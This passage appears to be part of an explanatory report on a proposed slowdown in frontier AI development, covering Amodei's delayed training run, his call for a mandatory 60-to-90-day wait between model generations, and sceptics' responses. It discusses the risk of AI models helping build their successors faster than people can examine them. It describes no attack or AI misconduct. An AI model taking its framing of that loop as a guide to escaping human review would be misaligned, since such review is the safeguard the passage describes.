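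The same month, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Three companies whose leaders had announced the Singularity supported him: Altman's OpenAI, Hassabis's Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI. President Trump disagreed, as did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most AI chips.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company had also stopped using each new leading model during its first 14 days for research on more capable successors. He asked Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compared the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

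The comparison fits the mathematics of the explosion well, because a minimum time between generations rules out infinite growth at a finite date. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, however capable the machines became. Progress could still be very fast if each generation were a large improvement, but people would have time to examine each model before it helped build the next.

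Sceptics see all this as a sales pitch. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can verify the new one. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The author accepts that a delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products and that its shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, objected that rules for the leading laboratories would let established companies shut out newcomers.

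By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that really delays risks falling behind. A delay is therefore better evidence of sincere concern than a podcast remark. But the concern is about a loop that may close soon, and Amodei asked for the speed limit because, he said, the loop had not closed yet.
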